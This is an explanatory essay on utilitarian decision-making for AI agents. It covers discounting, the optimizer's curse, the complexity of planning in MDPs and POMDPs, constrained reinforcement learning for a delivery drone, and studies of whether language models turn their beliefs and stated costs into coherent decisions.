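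Greaves explores the view that a rational agent should keep the whole range instead of choosing one number from it, which means the agent needs a new rule for deciding. A liberal rule permits any action unless some alternative is better for every value of *p* in the range, so both donating and doing nothing are permissible. A restrictive rule permits an action only if it is at least as good as every alternative for every value in the range, so neither is permissible, even though the agent must do one or the other. Greaves also considers the sceptic's view that the agent should just settle on a probability and maximise, and she allows that this may be correct. A program that stores one number for each probability does this automatically. It would donate at 0.34 and refuse at 0.33, and its output wouldn't show that the evidence couldn't distinguish between the two.

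*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between these cases and the simple ones fails, and that the problem is more serious than she thinks. If so, symmetry might not be enough to justify even helping the old lady.

### How far ahead to look

Designers rarely face this problem directly, because most agents have a setting, the discount factor, that limits how much the future counts. Suppose an action brings a benefit of 1 now and causes a harm of 3 ten steps later. With a discount factor of γ, the agent counts the harm as 3γ¹⁰.

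| Discount factor | Weight of the harm | Discounted harm | Net value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | Reject |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1.05 | −0.05 | Reject |
| 0.85 | 0.197 | 0.59 | 0.41 | Accept |

The decision changes at about 0.896, so an agent at 0.9 and one at 0.85 can choose differently even if they agree about the goal, the state and every prediction. The agent at 0.9 rejects the action only narrowly, even though the action does three times as much harm as good.

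The length of a step matters too. If the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 makes one decision a second, it gives a harm one minute away a weight of less than 0.002. If an engineer doubles the number of decisions per second without adjusting the discount factor, the agent gives each harm the weight it previously gave to a harm twice as far away.

A fixed horizon is cruder because it ignores everything after the cutoff. For the robot that looked 10 seconds ahead, a fall after 11 seconds did not affect any score. Computing time limited how far ahead the robot could look. The simulator could cover about 300 seconds of simulated time between decisions, and the designers divided this among 30 actions. Looking 20 seconds ahead would have left time for only 15 actions.

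Discounting is correct if it stands for a real probability. If there is a 10% chance at each step that something will prevent the harm, a factor of 0.9 per step gives the right expected value. The factor belongs in the transition model, however, and should apply only to effects that such an event would prevent. Without a probability behind it, discounting makes Smart's ripples fade in the agent's calculation whether or not they fade in the world. In the bednet example, suppose the population effect arrives after 40 years and the agent discounts by 5% a year. The 30 units shrink to less than 4. The agent then donates regardless of what it believes about population, but only because it has stopped counting most of the people affected.

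### The optimizer's curse

An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated value will tend to overestimate that action's value, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose an agent compares ten actions that are all really worth 0. Its estimates have independent errors that follow a standard normal distribution, so each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low and is typically wrong by about 1. There is an 82% chance that at least one action will appear to be worth more than 1. On average, the highest estimate will be 1.54, so the agent will get 1.54 less than it expected.

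The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let vᵢ be the true value of action *i* and eᵢ the agent's estimate of it. Let *c* be the action the agent chooses, which has the highest estimate, and *b* the action that is truly best. Then

e_c − v_c ≥ e_c − v_b ≥ e_b − v_b

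The first step holds because no action has a higher true value than *b*, and the second because no action has a higher estimate than *c*. If the estimates are unbiased, the last difference averages 0, so the first difference, which is the agent's disappointment, must average 0 or more.

The curse grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. The expected disappointment is 0.56 for two equal actions, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten, and *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a figure of around 2 for thirty. The curse shrinks when the options differ in true value. The following figures are for three actions worth −Δ, 0 and Δ.

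| Gap between actions (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave much smaller disappointments, such as 0.22 for a gap of 1, because of an error in its simulation. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the correct values. Errors that all the estimates share also weaken the curse. If a robot overestimates its battery life, every plan looks better by a similar amount, so no plan gains an advantage.

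#### Correcting the estimates

If all the estimates are equally reliable and the agent had the same expectations of every action beforehand, the action with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even though the agent overestimates its value. The optimizer's curse can change the decision when some estimates are less reliable than others, because a less reliable estimate is more likely to rank highest due to a large error. Errors in the utility function have the same effect as errors in prediction.

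Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about an action's value and combine it with a prior, meaning what the agent believed before it made the estimate. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation τ, and the estimate *e* has an error with standard deviation σ. The corrected value is

m + (e − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This correction moves every estimate towards the prior mean, and moves unreliable ones further. For example, suppose a familiar treatment has an estimate of 3 with an error of 0.5, and a new one has an estimate of 4 with an error of 2. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the corrected values are 2.4 and 0.8, so the agent should choose the familiar treatment. If the prior and the errors are right, the corrected values are the correct expectations given everything the agent has observed, and the action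 with the highest value no longer turns out worse than expected on average.

But the answer depends on the prior. If treatments vary a lot in value, with a standard deviation of 5, the corrected values are 2.97 and 3.45, and the new treatment is the better choice. The choice changes at a standard deviation of about 3.3. Ben-Haim asks where an agent should get these distributions, and for a new kind of action there may be no past record to use. If the prior is wrong, much of the optimizer's curse can remain. In the example with ten worthless actions, an agent that assumed a standard deviation of 1 would reduce the overestimate only from 1.54 to 0.77.

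The agent can sometimes estimate the prior from the options themselves. This is the idea behind hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which *The optimizer's curse* (2026) identifies both in Smith and Winkler's paper and in a similar one from the following year. The ten estimates would vary about as much as errors alone would make them, so an agent that knew the size of its errors could infer that the actions hardly differ and move all the estimates close to their average, which is near 0. This inference would be rough with only ten estimates, and it assumes that the actions are comparable.

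Ben-Haim discusses an alternative that needs no prior. The agent has a value it must achieve and chooses the action that would still achieve it under the largest error. If the treatment must be worth at least 1, the familiar one would still meet that requirement after an error of four standard deviations and the new one after an error of only 1.5, so the agent picks the familiar one. If it must be worth at least 3, the familiar one has no margin for error and the agent picks the new one. The designer has to supply the required value instead of a prior, and the choice can depend on it just as much.

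Before acting, an agent can also make a second estimate of the action it ranked highest. If the error in the second estimate is independent of the first, the second estimate is unbiased, because its error played no part in the selection. In the example with ten actions, the second estimate would average 0. Running the same simulator again wouldn't help if the original error came from a fault in the simulator, since the fault would still be there.

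## Finding the best action in limited time

An agent with a clear goal, full access to the state and perfect predictions still has to search for its best action. Stenseke studies this search alone by assuming a perfect predictor that gives the value of any action in a single step. Choosing one of *n* actions then takes time proportional to *n*, because the agent checks each action once and remembers the best so far. If it scores every action for each of several people and adds up the scores, the time grows with the number of actions multiplied by the number of people, which is still manageable.

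### From single actions to plans

A care robot might raise the bed, give water, give a painkiller and call a nurse, in any combination. It has to evaluate combinations because two medicines that each help may be dangerous together. Four actions give 15 possible plans, or 64 if the order matters. If the effects added up, the robot could judge each action alone and carry out every one with a positive value.

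| Actions available | Plans, ignoring order | Plans, counting order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | About 1 million | About 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 30 | About 1.07 billion | About 7.2 × 10³² |

If the order of actions doesn't matter, a computer that checks a billion plans per second needs about one second to check every plan that can be made from 30 actions, 13 days for 50 and 37 years for 60. (Stenseke gives the last figure as 37 billion years, which is an error.) Faster hardware helps little, since a computer twice as fast can handle only one more action in the same time.

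The agent has to check every combination of actions only if knowing the value of one doesn't help it predict the value of another. Real problems usually have more structure. If the 30 actions fall into six groups of five, and actions affect each other's results only within a group, the robot can find the best combination for each group separately. This takes 6 × 32 = 192 predictions instead of a billion.

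### Degrees of difficulty

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Four terms matter here:

- A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n². Doubling the input multiplies n² by four, while adding a single item doubles 2ⁿ.
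- A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Nobody has found a tractable method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.
- PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They are probably harder than anything in NP.
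- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is true of determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

These terms describe the worst case. An NP-hard problem can have many easy instances, and small instances are usually easy. Conversely, an algorithm whose running time grows as n¹⁰⁰ counts as tractable but is too slow to use in practice.

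### Without the perfect predictor

Without a perfect predictor, the agent has to work out probabilities from a model. One common kind is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. Stenseke's example has eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is raining, whether railway staff are stressed and whether a trolley is out of control. A table of every combination would need 255 separate probabilities, but the network needs only 22.

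A Bayesian network saves storage, but not necessarily time. To find the exact probability of a collision, the agent may have to sum over every combination of the other variables. Exact inference in these networks is NP-hard in general, but it is easy for some of them. If 30 yes-or-no variables form a chain, where each depends only on the one before, the calculation takes around 120 steps instead of a billion.

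Guaranteeing that an estimate is close to the true probability is also NP-hard in general. A tractable approximation exists for networks with no conditional probabilities close to zero, but this excludes many models a utilitarian agent would need, such as a model of a brake that almost never fails but kills people when it does.

When an agent can observe the full state, planning a sequence of actions means solving a Markov decision process (MDP). *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), notes that known methods find the best policy for an MDP in polynomial time, whether or not the number of steps is limited. Its proof suggests that using many processors in parallel won't speed this up dramatically.

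This result helps agents with full state access, but the planning time is polynomial in the number of states, and a room described by 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion states. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* distinguishes MDPs that list every state from those that describe states compactly through variables. For some compact descriptions, according to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, no algorithm can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. Full state access therefore makes planning tractable only if the environment has few enough states to list or a structure the agent can exploit.

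### Without full state access

In a POMDP, where the agent receives only evidence about the state, the best action can depend on everything the agent has observed. The tiger problem, in which an agent listens at two doors before opening one, has two states, three actions and two possible sounds. But over ten steps, the agent may have to choose after any of 1,023 possible histories of sounds. A policy assigns one of the three actions to each history, so there are 3¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 489 digits.

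*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* proves that finding the best policy for a POMDP with a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Allowing only policies with a short description makes the problem somewhat easier, but *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that it is probably still intractable.

If there is no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can determine, for every such POMDP, whether some policy achieves a given expected value. Stenseke takes this undecidability result from Madani and colleagues (2003).

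Discounting reduces how far ahead an agent needs to plan. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after step 100 adds less than 0.0003 to the total. An agent can therefore get within that amount of the best policy by planning 100 steps ahead, though finding the plan may still take far too long. A utilitarian agent can't use this shortcut, because the part of the future it would ignore may matter more than the part it considers.

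### What approximate planners achieve

Stenseke concentrates on exact solutions because utilitarianism, read strictly, requires the best action, and because anyone who accepts an approximation has to decide how close is close enough. If the best option is worth 100 and an approximation yields one worth 50, the theory has no standard for judging whether 50 is acceptable.

Some of the results also rule out good approximations. In the restless bandit problem, the things an agent isn't attending to keep changing. Stenseke's example is a kindergarten manager with more children than babysitters, where any child left alone may get into trouble. Even deciding whether the best policy earns more than zero is PSPACE-hard, so no tractable method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best result unless some widely held assumptions in computer science are false. If the limit on staff applies only on average,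 so the manager can use more babysitters at some times and fewer at others, tractable methods with guarantees exist.

Planners often do well on problems far too large to solve exactly. POMCP, a program that David Silver and Joel Veness described in 2010, draws possible states from the agent's belief and simulates what might happen next. It runs more simulations of actions that have done well so far, while still trying the others. POMCP performed well in a version of Pac-Man with hidden information and about 10⁵⁶ states, although nobody could compute the best possible score for comparison.

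Stenseke points out that games suit such methods because they often have simple states and clear rewards. A learning agent can also lose a million games without hurting anyone. A care robot can't learn by trial and error which medicines are dangerous to combine, so it needs a simulator that already contains this information.

### Whether perfect moral machines are impossible

From these results and similar ones about rules, logic and learning, Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". An obvious reply is that utilitarianism is, as Bales argued, a criterion of rightness, so it never required perfect calculation. Stenseke acknowledges in a footnote that Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick understood it this way. An agent may be able to carry out the best plan but have no way to find it, just as someone who doesn't know a safe's combination is still able to dial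 it.

The designer still needs a procedure for finding the best action, even if expected value replaces actual value. Jill, the doctor choosing between three drugs, could compare their expected values in a moment. An agent with 60 interacting treatments to choose from might have all the relevant evidence and still lack the time to calculate which plan has the highest expected value.

Also, Stenseke's conclusion rules out only a machine that finds the best answer to every possible problem, including the worst cases. The care robot deciding whether to call an ambulance has two actions and a known threshold, so it makes the best choice on its evidence every time. His conclusion does not show how much welfare a particular agent will lose in the situations it meets.

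Stenseke also proposes a Moral Tractability Thesis, which holds in part that a theory meant to guide an agent should set only problems the agent has the resources to solve. This seems right for decision procedures, but it would be odd as a condition on the criterion of rightness, since a faster processor could then turn a right action into a wrong one.

### Sampling and bounded search

An agent that cannot sum over every outcome can simulate some of them at random and take the average. The number of simulations it needs depends on how much the outcomes vary, and needn't grow with the number of possible outcomes. For example, suppose the care robot, with its usual 0.2 probability of illness and threshold of 0.1, can only simulate cases from its belief. It wrongly decides to wait 33% of the time with 5 simulations, 10% with 25, and under 4% with 45.

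Sampling tends to miss rare outcomes. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of 100,000 units, its expected loss is 10. But 1,000 simulations will include no such loss 90% of the time, and the agent will then treat the action as free of this risk. A designer can make the simulator produce disasters more often and reduce their weight to compensate, but this works only for disasters that somebody has thought of.

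A bounded search ignores most plans. One fast method builds a plan step by step, always adding the action that improves it most. Suppose an ambulance crew can't reach a patient because the front door is locked. Compared with doing nothing, only calling the crew is worth −2, only unlocking the door is worth −1, and doing both is worth 15. No single action is better than doing nothing, so the method stops before it finds the pair. An agent that checks every plan of up to two actions will find it, and with 30 possible actions this takes only 465 predictions if order doesn't matter, though the agent will still miss any rescue that requires three actions.

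### Stopping at a good enough plan

The economist Herbert Simon called choosing the first option that is good enough "satisficing". If one plan in 1,000 is good enough and an agent checks plans at random, it needs about 1,000 checks on average, whether there are a billion plans or a billion billion. The agent loses the difference in value between the plan it accepts and the best one, so it matters how good a plan must be to count as good enough.

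The agent can work out the threshold from the cost of searching. Suppose that a plan is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100, and that the delay from checking each one costs 0.5 units of welfare. If the best plan found so far is worth *r*, one more check improves it on average by

(100 − r)² / 200

This equals 0.5 when *r* is 90, so the agent should accept the first plan worth at least 90. On average, it will check ten plans and accept one worth 95, for a net value of 95 − 5 = 90. Checking 1,000 plans would find one worth about 99.9, but the delay would subtract 500. If each check subtracts 2 units instead, for example because the patient is bleeding, the threshold falls to 80.

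A utilitarian can accept this procedure because the threshold maximises expected welfare once the welfare lost by searching is included. Some philosophers also defend satisficing as a criterion of rightness, which a utilitarian cannot accept.

The procedure also requires the agent to know roughly how good the available plans are. An agent that only accepts a plan worth at least 90 will never stop searching if no plan is worth more than 60.

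### Rules chosen for their results

In 1981, the philosopher R. M. Hare defended a two-level version of utilitarianism. At the intuitive level, people follow simple rules without weighing the consequences. At the critical level, they reason as utilitarians to choose those rules and resolve conflicts between them. Hare called a being that could always think critically an "archangel" and one that relied entirely on intuition a "prole". The care robot's designer divides the work similarly by calculating the robot's threshold in advance.

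Following a rule can be very fast. If the agent has stored the right action for every situation, it only has to look up the answer. Stenseke also cites Lindner and colleagues (2020), who studied how hard it is to judge whether a plan is morally permissible. Under certain duty-based principles, the time needed grows in proportion to the size of the problem, while under utilitarianism the task is PSPACE-complete.

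But rules often shift the work to whoever has to write or apply them. A table that covers every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion entries, and somebody has to fill it in. "Do not harm anyone" is much shorter, but applying it requires many of the same predictions as a utilitarian calculation.

A program can also learn a compact rule from worked examples. A standard result in learning theory gives the number of examples it needs as

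n = (1/ε) × ln(H/δ)

where H is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error rate that the designer will tolerate, and δ is the probability of ending up with a worse rule than that. With a million candidates, a 5% error rate and a 1% chance of failure, about 370 examples are enough. If a careful utilitarian calculation takes an hour per case, a computer could prepare them in just over 15 days.

The formula assumes that one of the candidate rules is correct and that later cases resemble the examples. Finding a rule that fits the examples can be NP-hard. The error rate also counts all mistakes equally, so a rule that is right 95% of the time may be wrong in the cases where a mistake kills someone.

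An agent that relies on rules misses the better action whenever a rule is wrong. Stenseke calls this reliance "optimistic conservatism", because a rule may survive just by working fairly well, and an agent that always follows it will never discover a better one. Hare's view also requires the agent to know when to calculate. Analysing every case to find the exceptions would save no time, so the agent needs warning signs that are quick to detect, such as a conflict between two rules or a situation unlike any in its training.

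### Combining constraints with optimisation

In Hare's theory, the rules exist to produce good results. A designer can instead use rules to limit what an optimiser may do. McKinlay and colleagues list computational complexity among the weaknesses of utilitarianism, and report that researchers often combine ethical theories to make up for the weaknesses of each. They also repeat Stenseke's warning against picking attractive features from several theories without considering how those features fit into the agent's reasoning as a whole.

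In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) develop a precise method for combining an optimiser with constraints. Their example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. The drone moves around a grid, and each move has a 0.7 chance of going in the intended direction. It loses a point for every step before it reaches the hospital, where it earns a reward. The policy with the highest expected reward takes the shortest route, which passes over a children's playground.

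#### How the logic defines an obligation

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas express the drone's obligations in a logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism, which can express statements about chance over time, such as "the probability of never entering the playground is at least 0.75". An agent "sees to it" that a statement is true if its action makes the statement true whatever happens next. The agent's obligations follow from its utilities and probabilities. It *ought* to see to it that a statement is true if every action with the highest expected value guarantees that statement.

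In a small example, the agent can stop or continue. Stopping has an expected value of 7.5 and guarantees B. Continuing leads to a second choice, between an option worth 7 that guarantees A and an option worth 6.8 that doesn't. Continuing is therefore worth 7. Stopping is better, so the agent ought to see to it that B.

If the option that guarantees A were worth 10 instead, the agent should continue and then take it. But continuing doesn't guarantee A, because the agent could still choose wrongly afterwards. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add "strategic" obligations, which cover whatever every optimal policy guarantees if the agent follows it throughout. In this sense, the agent ought to see to it that A.

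The logic's utilities don't have to represent anyone's welfare, despite its name. With the drone's original reward, the logic implies that the drone *ought* to fly over the playground with high probability. So checking obligations can reveal that a reward function leads to behaviour its designer didn't want.

#### Checking a policy

The checking program first computes the optimal policy for a Markov decision process (MDP). It then removes every action that isn't part of the policy, so that only chance determines what happens next. An existing tool checks whether the required statement is true of the resulting process. If several policies are optimal, the program picks one, although the definition refers to all of them.

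Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the program on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over 3 million possible transitions. They report times for seven obligations, each of which took between 20 and 25 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. This fits the result that MDPs with a full list of states are tractable. But a situation described by only 16 yes-or-no facts can have more than 50,000 states. The method also needs full access to the state and known transition probabilities.

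The program can also check what an agent ought to do after something goes wrong. In one test, the drone should head for a checkpoint, but if the wind blows it towards the playground, it should return to its starting point and try again.

#### Correcting a policy

If the optimal policy violates a required obligation, a second algorithm changes the policy but not the reward function. The policy assigns a probability to each move in each square. The algorithm calculates how small changes to these probabilities would affect the expected reward and the chance of avoiding the playground. In the most successful version, it raises the chance of avoiding the playground whenever that chance is below 0.75, and otherwise raises the expected reward.

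| Policy | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | Near 0 | 142 |
| Pursues both aims at every step | Nearly 1 | Just under 110 |
| Alternates between the aims | About 0.75 | Almost 120 |

The constraint reduces the reward by about 22 units. A utilitarian designer would instead include the harm of flying over the playground in the utility function. Of the three policies in the table, the alternating one would then be best if the harm was between about 29 and 40 units. If the harm was smaller, the fast route would be worth the risk, and if it was larger, the safest policy would be worth the extra delay. A threshold of 0.75 therefore implies a rough value for the harm, even though the designer never states one.

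Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prefer explicit obligations because they make the trade-off easier to see than an adjusted reward does, and they recommend basing the threshold on a risk analysis. But a constraint stays the same when the stakes change, a drawback that a penalty in the reward avoids. Even if a patient would die unless the drone took the short route, the constraint would still require it to avoid the playground at least three times in four.

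Blocking forbidden actions during training does not by itself teach an agent to avoid them. In another experiment, agents explored 24 random grids while a "shield" stopped them from violating an obligation. Without the shield, agents that learned only from the reward would have met the obligation less than 20% of the time on average. Agents whose training also corrected the policy did much better, but their average still levelled off below the required probability. The designer would need to check each policy before removing its shield.

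Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also considered allowing the drone to cross the playground if its cargo was first inspected at a checkpoint. The policy that sent the drone to the checkpoint had an expected reward below 40, compared with almost 120 for avoiding the playground. Its reward was low because each move depended only on the drone's current square, so the drone couldn't switch to the short route after the inspection. Including in the state whether the cargo had been inspected would solve this but double the number of states.

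## Whether language models carry out the calculation

A language model learns to produce text from examples and is not programmed with the expected-value formula, so an observer has to discover from its answers whether it weighs consequences at all. The observer has three separate questions to answer: whether the model's behaviour fits stable probabilities, whether it chooses correctly when told how bad each mistake would be, and whether the preferences it shows when it is not told are utilitarian.

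Coherence tests can help assess a model's probabilities and stated costs, but they cannot show that its preferences are utilitarian. A perfectly coherent agent may care only about fuel economy or the citizens of one country.

### Testing choices without an answer key

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) gives two reasons to test whether choices are coherent instead of checking them against a list of right answers: such a list is often expensive to make, and it depends on which experts one asks. Scoring choices by their results rewards luck and penalizes good decisions that turn out badly, such as the care robot's decision to call an ambulance for a sleeping person.

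Helzner measures how coherent an agent is. He assumes that it picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(α × EV), where α is its sensitivity to expected value. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and as α grows it picks the option with the highest expected value more reliably. For the care robot, the expected loss is 1.6 for calling and 3.6 for waiting, so it would call 88% of the time with α = 1 but only 55% with α = 0.1.

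Choices alone are much weaker evidence of why an agent chose as it did. A robot that calls may put the probability of illness at 0.2 and regard a missed illness as nine times as bad as a needless call, or it may put the probability at 0.5 and regard a missed illness as 2.25 times as bad. In both cases, waiting has 2.25 times the expected cost of calling. Helzner found that realistic amounts of data determined α well but beliefs and utilities only weakly. Experimenters therefore usually ask for the belief separately, state the costs, or both.

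### One belief behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number can summarise what a model believes about a case. They gave nine models 500 cases of each of three problems: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a particular player in a game of Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two versions of a survey experiment will produce a higher average response. For each case, the model gave 16 separate responses: one numerical probability, two answers on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

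Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the model was told to act if the probability of an event was above 10%, offered a bet that wins 9 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, or told that missing the event is nine times as bad as a false alarm. An agent that maximises expected value treats these as the same decision. The care robot faces the same 9-to-1 ratio of losses.

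Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has some degree of belief *z* in each case, which an observer cannot see directly. The probability that it acts then follows

logit Pr(act) = β × [logit(z) − logit(t)]

where logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), *t* is the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and β is positive and measures how sharply it switches. If *t* is 0.1 and *z* is 0.2, a model with β = 1 acts 69% of the time and one with β = 5 acts 98% of the time. The test is to infer *z* from some of the responses and use it to predict the others. If a model's answers had no common source, this would fail.

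The formula's predictions were accurate for highly capable models. Their concordance, the share of pairs of cases put in the right order, was between 0.8 and 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. Less capable models scored much lower. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate even in a domain and a wording that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit the formula. Simply asking a model for a probability also captured most of its belief. In the best models, that one answer had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

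Concordance measures only the order of the cases, so a model could score well and still switch at the wrong belief. Smolin and Wilder therefore estimated *t* for each wording. Weaker models switched at different beliefs depending on whether the prompt described a threshold, a pair of costs or a bet, and they often needed a higher belief to bet. These differences largely disappeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model Smolin and Wilder plotted. They point out that caution about bets might be risk aversion and not a mistake, though risk aversion could justify a utilitarian agent's caution only if the points didn't stand for welfare.

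#### Beliefs that change without new evidence

A model that reasons before it answers may reach a different belief each time. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Decisions were also easier to predict from probabilities that followed the same reasoning as the decision than from those that followed different reasoning.

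Variation between runs can matter a good deal for an agent that acts on a threshold. A care robot that redid its reasoning every minute might estimate 0.05 and wait, then estimate 0.2 and call for help, although nothing about the person had changed. Averaging several runs would reduce the problem but take more computing time.

### Whether the probabilities are accurate

A model's beliefs can be stable and still be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before they tried. Every model overestimated how many it would solve. Most still did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although successive Claude models did improve.

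In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered the models contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned a dollar if it solved the task and lost a dollar if it failed. Each of the 512 trials had nine consecutive contracts, and the researchers chose tasks so that the model would solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it would solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

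The models' decisions were roughly what expected-utility maximisation would recommend if their own estimates were right. A risk-neutral agent that stands to win or lose a dollar should accept a contract whenever its chance of success is above 0.5. Suppose it estimates 0.8 on every task but succeeds on only half of them. It applies the rule correctly and accepts every contract, expecting to earn 60 cents on each, but because its estimates are too high it earns nothing on average.

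Experience helped some of the models. By the fifth contract, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. It had not become better at distinguishing tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail, but it could already do so better than chance, so declining the contracts with the lowest estimated chances of success avoided more failures than successes. GPT-4.1 also saw its own failures but hardly changed its behaviour. No model's estimates of its chances became fully realistic.

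Barkan and colleagues did not let the models reason at length in these two experiments, because the models might have solved the task while estimating whether they could. They did allow reasoning in a third experiment, on software problems that take many steps. All ten models were overconfident in that experiment too. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and the reasoning models did no better than the rest. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers warn that models' estimates of whether they can succeed could quickly become more accurate.

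### Acting on stated costs

A good probability estimate is no use to an agent that can't combine it with the stakes. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested this step in six small models, three from Google's Gemma 4 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. Some users need small models because they have to keep their data on their own machines or can't afford a large model for every decision.

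Yamin and colleagues turned ten rows from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as medicine, finance and equipment failure, into short descriptions. One describes a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses. They first asked each model five times for the probability of an outcome, such as the student dropping out, without mentioning any decision. They then presented the same evidence with two actions and the cost of each mistake. If unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to support a student who drops out costs 1,000, the decision threshold is a dropout probability of 100/1,100, or about 0.09.

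Yamin and colleagues presented each case with five pairs of costs and in eight wordings, and repeated each combination twice, for a total of 16,000 prompts. Some wordings described the choice as buying insurance, others as placing a bet or taking a guaranteed payment. Because the evidence never changed, they could separate two mistakes that look alike in the final answer.

Suppose a model first estimates that the student has a 0.7 chance of dropping out. After the costs are introduced, it lowers the estimate to 0.05 and offers no support. That decision is consistent with the new estimate, but the costs were not a good reason to change the estimate. If the model instead keeps the estimate at 0.7 and offers no support, the estimate is stable but the decision contradicts it.

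Both mistakes were common. When the prompt asked for a direct answer, a quarter to a half of every untrained model's decisions contradicted the belief it had just stated, compared with half for a coin toss. The larger models were hardly better than the smaller ones. Mentioning the costs also shifted the stated probabilities by about 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what random variation explains. A shift of that size could move the care robot's belief from 0.2 to below its threshold of 0.1. The formula multiplies probabilities by utilities, so it gives the wrong total if the utilities have already altered the probabilities.

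Writing out the calculation helped the larger models. When prompted to estimate the probability, work out the payoffs and compare the expected values, Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B contradicted themselves in only 5 to 8% of decisions. The three smaller models still did so in 15 to 50% of decisions, even when the prompt included a worked example.

#### What training changed

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on examples that each paired a model's own earlier belief with the action that belief implies. They never used the true outcomes as targets, because they wanted to teach the step from belief to action without changing the belief. They kept five datasets and some of the wordings out of the training to test whether the models had learned the procedure or only the examples.

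Training for direct answers reduced the contradictions in every model, and the improvement carried over almost fully to new subjects but less well to new wordings. When training left out a whole type of payoff, such as bets and trades, the models still contradicted themselves in 16 to 43% of decisions of that type. Training to write out the calculation gave the best results on familiar wordings, with fewer than 2% contradictions in the three models that were already fairly good at it. But on unfamiliar types of payoff, three of the six models did worse than they had with the same kind of prompt without training. They had apparently learned to fill in calculations of a familiar form and had trouble recognising the same decision in a different one.

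The pattern was the opposite for keeping the belief steady. The trained models' probabilities barely moved with new wording, but the distortion doubled or tripled with new subjects.

#### Noticing that a cost is missing

In a further test, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in half of the prompts with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. For example, the prompt about the student might give the time an intervention takes but not the cost of an unnecessary one. The model had to report a probability, identify any missing costs, and make a decision only if none were missing.

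| System | Correctly identified what was missing, if anything | Also made the right decision where one was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 11–43% | 30% at most |
| Untrained, with reasoning or a worked example | 87% at most | About 70% for the larger models |
| Trained, direct answer | 85–99.7% | 78–94% |
| Two trained models in sequence | Same as the row above | 88–99% for five of the six |

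The scores of 11 to 43% are below the 50% that a program would have scored by always answering "nothing is missing", since half of the prompts were complete.

The last row describes a system that routes each prompt through up to two models. The first checks whether the prompt gives all the costs. If it does, the case goes to a second model, which Yamin and colleagues trained only to decide complete cases. Models that had to do both jobs in one answer got worse at deciding. Even after the more successful kind of training, they erred on 12 to 27% of complete cases, compared with 2 to 18% for the specialist. On the smallest Gemma model, routing did not beat the single trained model but came within two percentage points of it.

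A rough estimate of a missing cost can be enough to make a decision, as it was for the care robot, but the test treats every decision with a missing cost as impossible. If the student has a 0.8 chance of dropping out and a missed case costs 1,000, support is worthwhile as long as an unnecessary intervention costs less than 4,000. To score perfectly on the test, a model would have to refuse to decide even if it knew roughly what 45 minutes of a tutor's time costs.

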